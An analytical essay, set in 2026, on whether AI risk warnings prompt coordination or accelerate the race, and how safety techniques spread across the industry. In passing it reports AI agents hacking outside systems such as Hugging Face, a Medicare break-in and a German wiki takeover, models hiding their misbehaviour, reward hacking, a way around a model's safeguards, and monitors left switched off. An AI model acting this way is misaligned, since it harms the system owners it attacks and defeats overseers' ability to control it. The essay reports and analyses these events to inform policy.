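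Many of the signatories were powerful people in the industry, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Several executives might privately prefer a slower pace but keep racing because each thinks the others disagree. A public list of names can correct that mistake even if no ordinary voter reads it.

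The next major warning was angrier. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Several current employees supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

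On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He proposed that every frontier company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

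Within four days, two of Amodei's main rivals had also said AI needed to slow down. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the remaining obstacles, including the profit motive, competition at home and abroad, and President Trump, who opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

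On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

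- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
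- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and good practice. The Accord creates no new legal requirements for now, though it says that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

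These commitments are more specific than a promise to be responsible. An independent auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to board members who have a duty to make sure the company fixes it. But the four layers don't include the limit on the pace of development that Amodei had wanted. They also don't require a company to tell the public what its auditors find, so the Accord does less for public awareness than for oversight inside each company.

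In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, as if that settled the matter. On the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

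### Did the warnings cause any of this?

The warnings and the incidents came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. When Coxon resigned, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had been public for seven weeks, and news had just broken of its agents taking over a German wiki. Companies and politicians might have responded to the incidents even if he had said nothing, and they might have ignored his resignation if there had been fewer incidents that year.

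The response to a 2023 statement suggests that warnings may do little without incidents. In May of that year, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It got a great deal of press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues see little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulation, and searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. In 2026, by contrast, the president signed a document less than three weeks after Amodei's essay.

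This suggests that warnings work much better when people can connect them to something that has happened. But AI was also far more capable and more widely used by 2026, so a politician might have taken the same warning more seriously simply from having watched the technology improve for three years.

The incidents don't fully explain the response either. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, and METR published its investigation in August, but the leaders of the main companies agreed on the need to slow down only in September, after Coxon's resignation. This timing fits the idea that a dramatic warning can move people to act on facts they already know, but it also fits the simpler idea that one more incident was enough.

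Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face incident. He doesn't give Coxon as a reason, but his account calls for a little caution, since a chief executive has an incentive not to say that a departing employee forced him to change position. His description of the agents links to METR's investigation, so at least part of his public case rested on evidence that outsiders had published.

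The Accord's clause about models entering systems in unintended ways likewise came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents. Disclosure seems to have influenced at least what the companies promised, even if it didn't determine whether they made any promises.

Private warnings apparently achieved less. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is one case, and executives may reject many internal warnings for good reasons. Still, it fits the view that evidence is harder to ignore once customers, competitors and governments have it too.

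Karnofsky hoped that proof of a serious risk would persuade many developers to slow down, so a harder test of his proposal is whether the evidence changed the minds of incautious actors. Amodei had been warning about AI for years and had signed the July statement, so his essay shows a cautious actor becoming more cautious. Altman's promise to admit evaluators and the decisions by Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the Accord are better evidence of influence. But a company could adopt the controls in the Accord without slowing down, so signing it didn't prove much about anyone's view of the risk.

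OpenAI did make one obviously costly decision when it put off going public. Altman said the company would wait until it could make confident decisions about safety. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay wouldn't leave it short of money.

### What the promises amounted to by November

Trump's position changed less than the companies' did. He went from opposing a slowdown to endorsing safety controls that didn't require one. His administration also took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is a modest part of the international effort the employees had requested in July, but companies couldn't have set one up on their own.

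At the end of November, two months after the Accord had mentioned the possibility of future laws, Amodei was still describing what legislation might look like. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he presented an early outline with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier development.

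He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, then start pretraining in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Unlike most of what companies had said since July, these delays meant giving up time in a race that Anthropic might lose.

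Anthropic's six-week training delay probably had a tiny effect on the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This estimate comes from a model and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it would have to be more than ten times too low for the delay to postpone those capabilities by a month. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors had not promised to wait. The July signatories had wanted tools for slowing the whole frontier together because they expected this problem, but four months later those tools were still only proposals.

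## Can warnings speed up the race or fail to be believed?

A warning about AI can backfire. Some listeners hear that the technology is dangerous and decide they must have it before anyone else does. Others decide the warning is a sales pitch and ignore both it and the next one. It is hard to prevent both reactions at once, because the details that make a warning believable are often the ones that make the technology look attractive.

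### How a warning becomes an advertisement

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued such risks in *Information Hazards* (2011). One is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm can't investigate every possible method, so if defenders keep talking about viral weapons, an attacker may infer that viruses deserve more of his time than explosives. Bostrom also describes an idea hazard, in which a general idea is harmful even without technical detail. For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a capable team needs.

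Most AI developers don't want to hurt anyone, but they also have to decide what to work on. A system that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, so anyone who warns that AI could do this is also saying that AI could become that capable.

Karnofsky's essay *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023, describes how a warning about AI can speed up the race. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it hastily could be a disaster for everyone. The friend won't care about the disaster without believing in the power, so you start with the power. But the power is also easier to understand than the danger, and the friend rushes off to help the right country or company build powerful AI first. Karnofsky calls this way of thinking the competition frame, as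 opposed to the caution frame, in which the main worry is that people will make a mistake and everyone will lose. He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them.

### Did warnings start earlier races?

The most famous candidate for a warning that sped up a race is from 1939, when the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They first wanted to keep uranium ore from the Belgian Congo out of German hands, and they approached Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). This led to a letter to President Roosevelt, and the United States went on to build the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme never came close to building one. By 1945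 Szilard feared the American bomb instead and was drafting a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

The American government responded slowly to this warning, so it is a less clear case of an alarm causing the danger it warned about than it looks. Roosevelt took more than two months to meet Alexander Sachs, who was to deliver the letter, and then set up a committee, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The money he had promised didn't arrive. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* recounts that Szilard then suggested he would let an article on the research be published unless the government paid. The project moved from research to development only in 1941, and by then a British committee was also pressing the Americans to act.

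Historians of the bomb disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital, while The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes it as less central to the project's success than people realise. The United States would probably have started a bomb project anyway, though a delay of even a few months might have meant that the war ended before the bomb was ready. Szilard's case also differs from that of Karnofsky's friend, because Szilard wanted an American bomb programme, asked for one, and was understood.

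OpenAI's origins are a closer match. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made the exchange public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

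In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. All three feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but Brockman and Sutskever now feared that Musk might too. The founders' fear had begun partly as a fear of the technology and had become a fear of the wrong person controlling it, which is the competition frame.

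Published warnings probably contributed to this. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, and had met him by the end of 2015. If so, Bostrom's warnings may have helped create an attention hazard, a term he coined.

Altman gave more of the credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. That may have been a taunt, as Digital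 Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests, since Yudkowsky had said he cried after OpenAI's creation. Even so, Altman was in a good position to know why he had helped start the company.

Once language models could earn billions, companies would have raced to build them even if nobody had warned of extinction. DeepMind was already at work when Altman wrote to Musk. It later planned large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits "to try to kill it", according to an email from Altman quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman also had hopes for the technology, not only fears. In a 2015 blog post he wrote that a superintelligence might help people upload their minds and live forever in computers, according to the NonZero Newsletter.

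The warnings therefore seem more likely to have changed who joined the race, and when, than whether it happened. That could still do serious harm, because an extra well-funded competitor leaves everyone less time for safety research. Karnofsky concedes that a world without efforts to raise awareness might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived. He still thinks it would have been worse off, because almost nobody would have been aware of the risks or working on them. Whether he is right depends on how much time was lost because of the warnings and how much the people they alerted achieved, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

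### When the listener is a government

Karnofsky worries most about national-security officials, whose culture he sees as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries. When they hear about a dangerous technology, they may want to build it first, and they may take less interest in a danger all countries share. In his 2022 analysis of the imaginary company Magma, he added that approaching governments clumsily could prompt them to deploy their most advanced systems before their rivals do. A government rushing to deploy might skip safety tests it would otherwise have waited for.

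Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 gives some idea of how governments react to warnings. The company said Mythos was too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a *New York Times* story republished by the Miami Herald, reported that within two weeks, central banks and ministers in several countries were trying to work out how exposed they were. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the model a second wake-up call for China, after ChatGPT. Some Chinese researchers privately feared that their country would fall further behind. The American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* says American agencies also wanted access.

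Wanting access to a model, or protection from it, differs from racing to build one. The clearest calls to race came in June, after the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two strongest models. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that politicians across Europe demanded faster development of their own AI, and that a former British security minister complained that Britain had put safety ahead of competitive capacity.

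That is the reaction Karnofsky feared, but the politicians were responding to the loss of access rather than to a warning. Anthropic understood that the order arose from a reported way around one model's safeguards, according to the Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The American government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Before the order, the European Commission had already published its plan to triple data-centre capacity. A European scramble may not speed up frontier AI development much anyway. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the next comparable advance in hacking ability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

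### What is left to give away in 2026

Major governments and investors already know that AI is powerful. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, which draws more interest to AI than a warning about extinction would. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic therefore gives rivals little they don't already have.

Specific warnings, such as the news that a model can break into well-defended software, can still speed up the race. The leaks of governments' hacking tools after 2013 are a precedent. They reduced uncertainty and helped the techniques spread, according to The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box*.

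Competitors were already close behind Mythos. Other companies were developing similar systems, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. Anthropic expected others to release comparable models within 18 months. The announcement could hardly have brought those models forward by more than a few months, and it gave defenders time to start fixing their software.

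Whether a warning speeds up the race also depends on the kind of danger it describes. A government that hears about a new cyberweapon may want one, but a misaligned system threatens its owner. News that a model ignores instructions and hides what it has done is therefore a reason to be wary of building something similar. Such news works only on rivals who think they would have the same trouble, and a confident rival may believe its own engineers are better.

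### Are companies' warnings just marketing?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules for the strongest models in June 2026, three months before he called for a slower pace. Outside experts would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might one day look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear materials.

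Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* told readers to expect accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or that it was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* said Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crushed his competition.

The marketing charge relies on the same mechanism as the attention hazard, but with customers as the audience. They hear that a model is dangerous enough to alarm central banks and conclude that it must be worth paying for. The other charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, in this case so that its rivals can't afford to comply. David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, repeated this charge in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports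 Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

That is a reasonable answer about start-ups, but it doesn't cover competitors of Anthropic's own size. Karpf's criticism of the September essay is harder to dismiss. He thinks Amodei believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also notes that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little, but it would cost more for a large rival that had to start from nothing.

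Sacks and Karpf both accuse Amodei of serving his company's interests, but Sacks objects to creating a regulator at all, while Karpf wants the government to regulate AI without letting the industry design the rules. Neither accusation shows that the danger is unreal. A vaccine maker has a motive to exaggerate the threat of a disease, but the disease may still be spreading. The motive does make a company's warning weak evidence on its own.

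A related complaint is that warnings direct attention to the wrong place. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping AI away from bad actors concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies, while work to secure society's computer systems is underfunded. That would be a bad result even if every warning were sincere.

### Why it matters what a warning costs

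How much a warning tells us depends on how likely the company would have been to give it if nothing were wrong. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has found a serious danger. If it has, it will publish a warning 90 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, it will still publish one 60 per cent of the time, because alarming essays bring attention. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises your estimate only to about 27 per cent:

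0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Now suppose that the company stops a valuable training run instead. Even a company that has found a danger might do this only half the time, but one that has found nothing would do it perhaps 5 per cent of the time. Your estimate should then rise to about 71 per cent:

0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

The numbers are invented, but they show why an expensive action can be much better evidence than an essay. The action's value as evidence depends on whether it would be too expensive for a company that didn't believe its own warning.

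Some of the actions of 2026 pass this test better than others. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest runs for longer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos from most customers, but it also gained worldwide publicity and the gratitude of the organisations it let in, so self-interest could also explain that decision. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals, partly to signal that the company was serious. This is weaker evidence, because a company trying to capture its regulator would also spend money to get its preferred rules passed.

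Sacrifices can show that people are sincere, but not that they are right, since people sometimes give up their careers for mistaken beliefs. To establish that a warning is accurate, someone else has to examine the evidence, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos. The institute, a government body, confirmed that the model could carry out complex cyberattacks that no earlier model had completed, which made it harder to believe that Anthropic had made up the ability.

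An outside check is worth less if the checker depends on the company. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access copies the way supervisors work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. He expects that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fraction of what the employees around them earn. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. The comparison may be too harsh, but an evaluator with secure outside funding and a right to publish would be more convincing.

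### What false alarms do to trust

Amodei once predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he has more recently described AI as multiplying what workers produce rather than destroying jobs, and that Altman has changed his message in a similar way as their companies headed for the stock market. They may have learned something new, but a sceptic will conclude that they changed their message to suit investors.

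People remember failed forecasts for a long time and easily turn them into jokes about the forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. A *Fortune* headline that ran beside Ma's article in August 2026 still contrasted this advice with a shortage of imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, although technicians and radiologists do different jobs.

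Some apparent false alarms are good warnings. If a company warns about five unrelated dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, there is a 59 per cent chance that none will. In that case, the company would still have been right to give all five warnings, but the public might remember them as five mistakes. A warning can also look false because it worked. If defenders fix the flaws that Mythos found before anyone exploits them, nobody will see the attacks they prevented.

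Karnofsky fears a potentially disastrous case in which training only teaches AI systems to hide their misbehaviour. Alarming incidents would then become rare, and people might decide that the problem is solved. Anyone who had warned the public about visible incidents without explaining this possibility would find it very hard to regain attention.

Saying less may not protect trust, either. Amodei argues that honesty about risks is no worse for a company's credibility than ignoring dangers people already sense, and may be better. He is probably right that silence would look suspicious. But an honest company can still lose trust by presenting a possibility as if it were a forecast. It would lose less if it gave a rough probability and a date, said what evidence would change its mind, and publicly acknowledged that evidence when it arrived.

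### What to put in a warning

Karnofsky has mixed feelings about spreading the bare message that AI is powerful and coming soon, or that it is dangerous in some unspecified way. Either could encourage people to race. He would rather people understood that a misaligned system could turn against everyone, including its developers, and that reassuring test results can be misleading. He also wants them to expect developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it. These points give a rival who accepts them a reason to slow down, and they are specific enough for a critic to argue with.

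The most useful facts about an incident are usually about how control failed. A developer can publish what its staff asked the system to do, what it did instead, whether it tried to hide this, how long it took anyone to notice and which safeguard was missing. In the Medicare case, the break-in and OpenAI's slowness to notice it are alarming enough without details of which flaw the agent used, what commands it ran or how its training had made it good at breaking in. A developer can also leave out boasts about the model's strength, since they add nothing to the evidence and are what customers and competitors would like to hear.

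A company's warning is harder to believe when it leaves things out, so an independent evaluator should see the full record and say publicly whether it supports the company's account. The company should also be matter-of-fact about what it is withholding. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and work harder to find it.

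This approach works less well when the capability is itself the danger. Anthropic couldn't have warned banks about Mythos without revealing that an AI model could find serious flaws in the software they relied on. It announced the capability but gave only selected organisations access to the model, including more than 40 that provide technology for critical infrastructure. Rivals learned that such a model was possible, but the software's maintainers could start fixing the flaws.

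## How does a published safety technique lower risk across the industry?

Unlike a warning, a safety technique can lower risk without changing anyone's mind about the danger, if other developers use it. The developer that invented it has a strong reason to want them to, because its own good behaviour can't protect anyone from a disaster caused by a competitor.

### Five developers and one technique

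Suppose five companies build frontier AI, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 81.5 per cent. The total risk is therefore about 18.5 per cent, even though each company's own risk is only 4 per cent.

One company now invents a technique that cuts its own risk to 1 per cent. If nobody else uses it, total risk falls only to 15.9 per cent:

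1 − 0.99 × 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.159

If three of the other four developers adopt the technique and one does not, total risk is 7.8 per cent, and about half of it comes from that one developer. If all five use it, total risk is 4.9 per cent.

AI developers won't all be equally careful. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that even if 90 per cent of the groups building advanced AI are highly safety-conscious, the other 10 per cent may be the most likely to scale up and release powerful models. They therefore argue against publishing AI research indiscriminately, since incautious developers benefit too. But the same premise favours sharing a pure safety technique with everyone.

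The last column of this table shows a hypothetical case in which one of the five companies is reckless and starts with a 20 per cent risk. The technique would also cut that risk by three quarters, to 5 per cent.

| Who uses the technique | Total risk if all five start at 4% | Total risk if one starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5% | 32.1% |
| Only the inventor, a careful company | 15.9% | 29.9% |
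| Everyone but one (in the last column, the reckless company) | 7.8% | 23.2% |
| Everyone | 4.9% | 8.7% |

If only the reckless company adopted the technique, total risk would be 19.3 per cent, which is lower than if only the four careful companies did. But the reckless company is probably the hardest to persuade.

The example makes the strong assumption that the companies' failures are independent. If all five would fail in the same circumstances, total risk would start at only 4 per cent, but it would stay there until the last company adopted the technique. The example also treats any single failure as fatal. But in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins. If so, each careful company also helps contain the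 others' failures, and a holdout does less damage than the table shows.

### From a paper to a safer model

A published technique makes another developer's model safer only if that developer learns of it, reproduces it, accepts its drawbacks and applies it properly. If each step succeeds four times in five, all four succeed about 41 per cent of the time. In the example with five equal developers, total risk would then be about 11.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent under full adoption.

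A published paper is easy to find, but the failures its authors learned from may never be published. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance. It says organisations learn about AI's failure modes and attack patterns in isolation and share what they learn inconsistently, if at all.

Reproducing a technique can take a lot of engineering. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). He said it took a good amount of effort to make them work, and even more to make them cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt easily. If a developer publishes a technique that works but isn't yet practical, every other company that wants to use it has to do the remaining engineering itself.

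The next obstacle is the *safety tax*, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a technique imposes on whoever uses it. Karnofsky's case for working at a frontier company rests largely on making this tax small. He compares this effort to the development of solar power. Clean energy as useful as coal once seemed out of reach, but after heavy spending on research, solar panels could compete on their own merits. He hopes AI companies can likewise do the expensive work once and produce something "not very expensive" that their competitors will want.

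One of his more mundane candidates is searching training data for cases where a model accidentally earned a reward for cheating, lying or seeking power, and removing them. OpenAI later had trouble with a training run that rewarded hunting for hidden files, which suggests that the idea was worth copying. Another mundane candidate is limiting how fast data can leave a company's network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal.

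A developer can also have a good technique and fail to use it. OpenAI already had monitors and thought they were useful, but it left them off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Publishing a safety technique can weaken the incentive to invent one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the inventor pays the whole cost up front and its rivals share the benefit. His preferred remedies are public grants and compulsory insurance against catastrophe, ideally through a single insurer that would pay for research on everyone's behalf. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the article. The economic argument doesn't depend on his remedies, but it implies that inventors need something in return if they are to keep publishing.

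### What the inventor gets out of it

Dario Amodei thinks a company that invents a safety technique attracts better staff, and that this helps drive his "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Large customers and reporters sometimes have a similar effect when they ask why a company lacks a safeguard that its competitor offers.

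For this mechanism to work, a rival only has to notice that it is losing good engineers, even if it doesn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works quietly and in many places at once.

He doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that copied it, so his account is hard to check. A company can also become "much more interested" in a practice without doing it well. Recruits can see whether a company has published a safety policy, but they can't easily tell whether its monitors are running. Competition for their approval should therefore spread visible practices faster than effective ones that are hard to see.

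Recruits also differ in what they want. Karnofsky says many of the best people at Anthropic are there because they want to accept the safety tax, and that their talent gives the company some slack to do so. But he also told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, its rivals would celebrate, partly because they could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. So some companies can recruit better by being cautious, and others by moving fast. The race to the top probably has most influence on companies that compete for the same worried engineers, and least on the reckless company in the table.

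### What has spread so far

The safety technique with the longest record of adoption is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017. Amodei, a co-author, brought the technique to Anthropic when he later co-founded the company. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, relied on it. According to Trout, by late 2025 AI companies had refined RLHF and its descendants extensively and still depended on them for their most advanced systems.

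One descendant trains a model on written principles. Anthropic published its version, constitutional AI, in December 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, which reduces the need for human judges. About two years later, OpenAI researchers published deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The methods are clearly related, but the resemblance doesn't prove OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. Karnofsky counts constitutional AI among the methods that have spread throughout the industry. It had an advantage that many safety techniques won't have, because a model that reliably follows written instructions is a better product.

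Frameworks for managing frontier risk spread faster. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with Christiano and METR, the evaluation group, on the idea of a *responsible scaling policy*, which links what a model can do to the protections it needs. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make the model hard to jailbreak. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In July 2025 an interviewer at 80,000 Hours described such policies as perhaps the dominant framework for managing risk inside AI companies.

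Karnofsky considers the results mixed. He wanted the policies to push companies to develop better protections and to give regulators something to build on. Many outsiders took them as promises to stop if the protections weren't ready, whatever competitors did. METR's original materials had allowed a company to go ahead if equally capable and equally unprotected rivals were doing so, provided it was open about the situation. When an early version of a practice spreads quickly, its mistakes spread too. Karnofsky thinks some companies made commitments they shouldn't have, for instance about protecting weights from theft, and that revising them has been painful because people see each change as a betrayal.

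The policies also face the holdout problem. The interviewer argued that if every leading company has such a policy, and each one's only excuse for going ahead is that the others might, they should be able to stop together. Karnofsky agreed, but said a couple of real defectors would change what the rest should do.

In the fastest case, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise within four days. This is consistent with a race to the top, but the companies were also responding to a run of embarrassing incidents and an impatient government. The independent auditors that the White House Accord called for might also see much less than someone working inside the company.

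RLHF took about five years to go from the 2017 paper to a mass-market product. Two rivals copied the idea of a scaling policy within eight months, and a promise to admit evaluators spread within days. We would expect this order if companies can copy a promise more easily than a technique. The number of companies that have "adopted" a practice is a poor measure of how much safer they are.

### The seat belt

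Volvo's three-point seat belt is a well-known example of a company sharing a safety invention with its competitors. Earlier diagonal belts had the buckle at the height of the ribcage, where it could injure internal organs. Nils Bohlin, who joined Volvo in 1958, designed a belt that crossed the chest and the hips, stayed in place under load, and was easy to fasten with one hand. Volvo says it immediately made the patent available to all car makers.

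But customers were sceptical. Before launching the belt worldwide, Volvo ran sled tests and trial impacts on every kind of belt available, and its own gave by far the best protection. With those results, the company introduced the belt in the United States in 1963.

Seat belts saved 329,715 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than all other vehicle safety technologies combined, according to *seat belts save lives*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA. But NHTSA figures show that only 58 per cent of Americans were wearing one in 1994, 35 years after Volvo first sold the belt, and use didn't reach 87 per cent until 2013. Laws helped raise belt use, which was above 92 per cent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, and 83 per cent in the others.

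Volvo's generosity removed one obstacle, but other carmakers still had to install the belt and people had to wear it. Some of the belt's advantages are hard to reproduce in AI. It barely affects a car's speed, it costs little, anyone can watch a crash test, and it protects the person who wears it. Even so, millions of people didn't wear it. A developer that takes on a safety tax gets only a small share of the benefit if the technique prevents a worldwide disaster, so it has less reason to adopt the technique voluntarily than a driver has to wear a belt. Karnofsky himself sees no way to reduce AI risk to a really low level without government policy.

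### Sharing mistakes in American aviation

Airlines share information about what goes wrong as well as what works. Two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. In February 1997, a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within a decade. The FAA and the industry formed a joint safety team that year to look for hazards before they caused accidents, and airlines voluntarily adopted the measures it developed.

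The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The FAA credits the safety team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from sharing. ASIAS, the best-known data-sharing programme, explains almost none of it. According to its own timeline, ASIAS began in October 2007, when the safety team was already reporting the 83 per cent reduction. Earlier voluntary reporting may have contributed.

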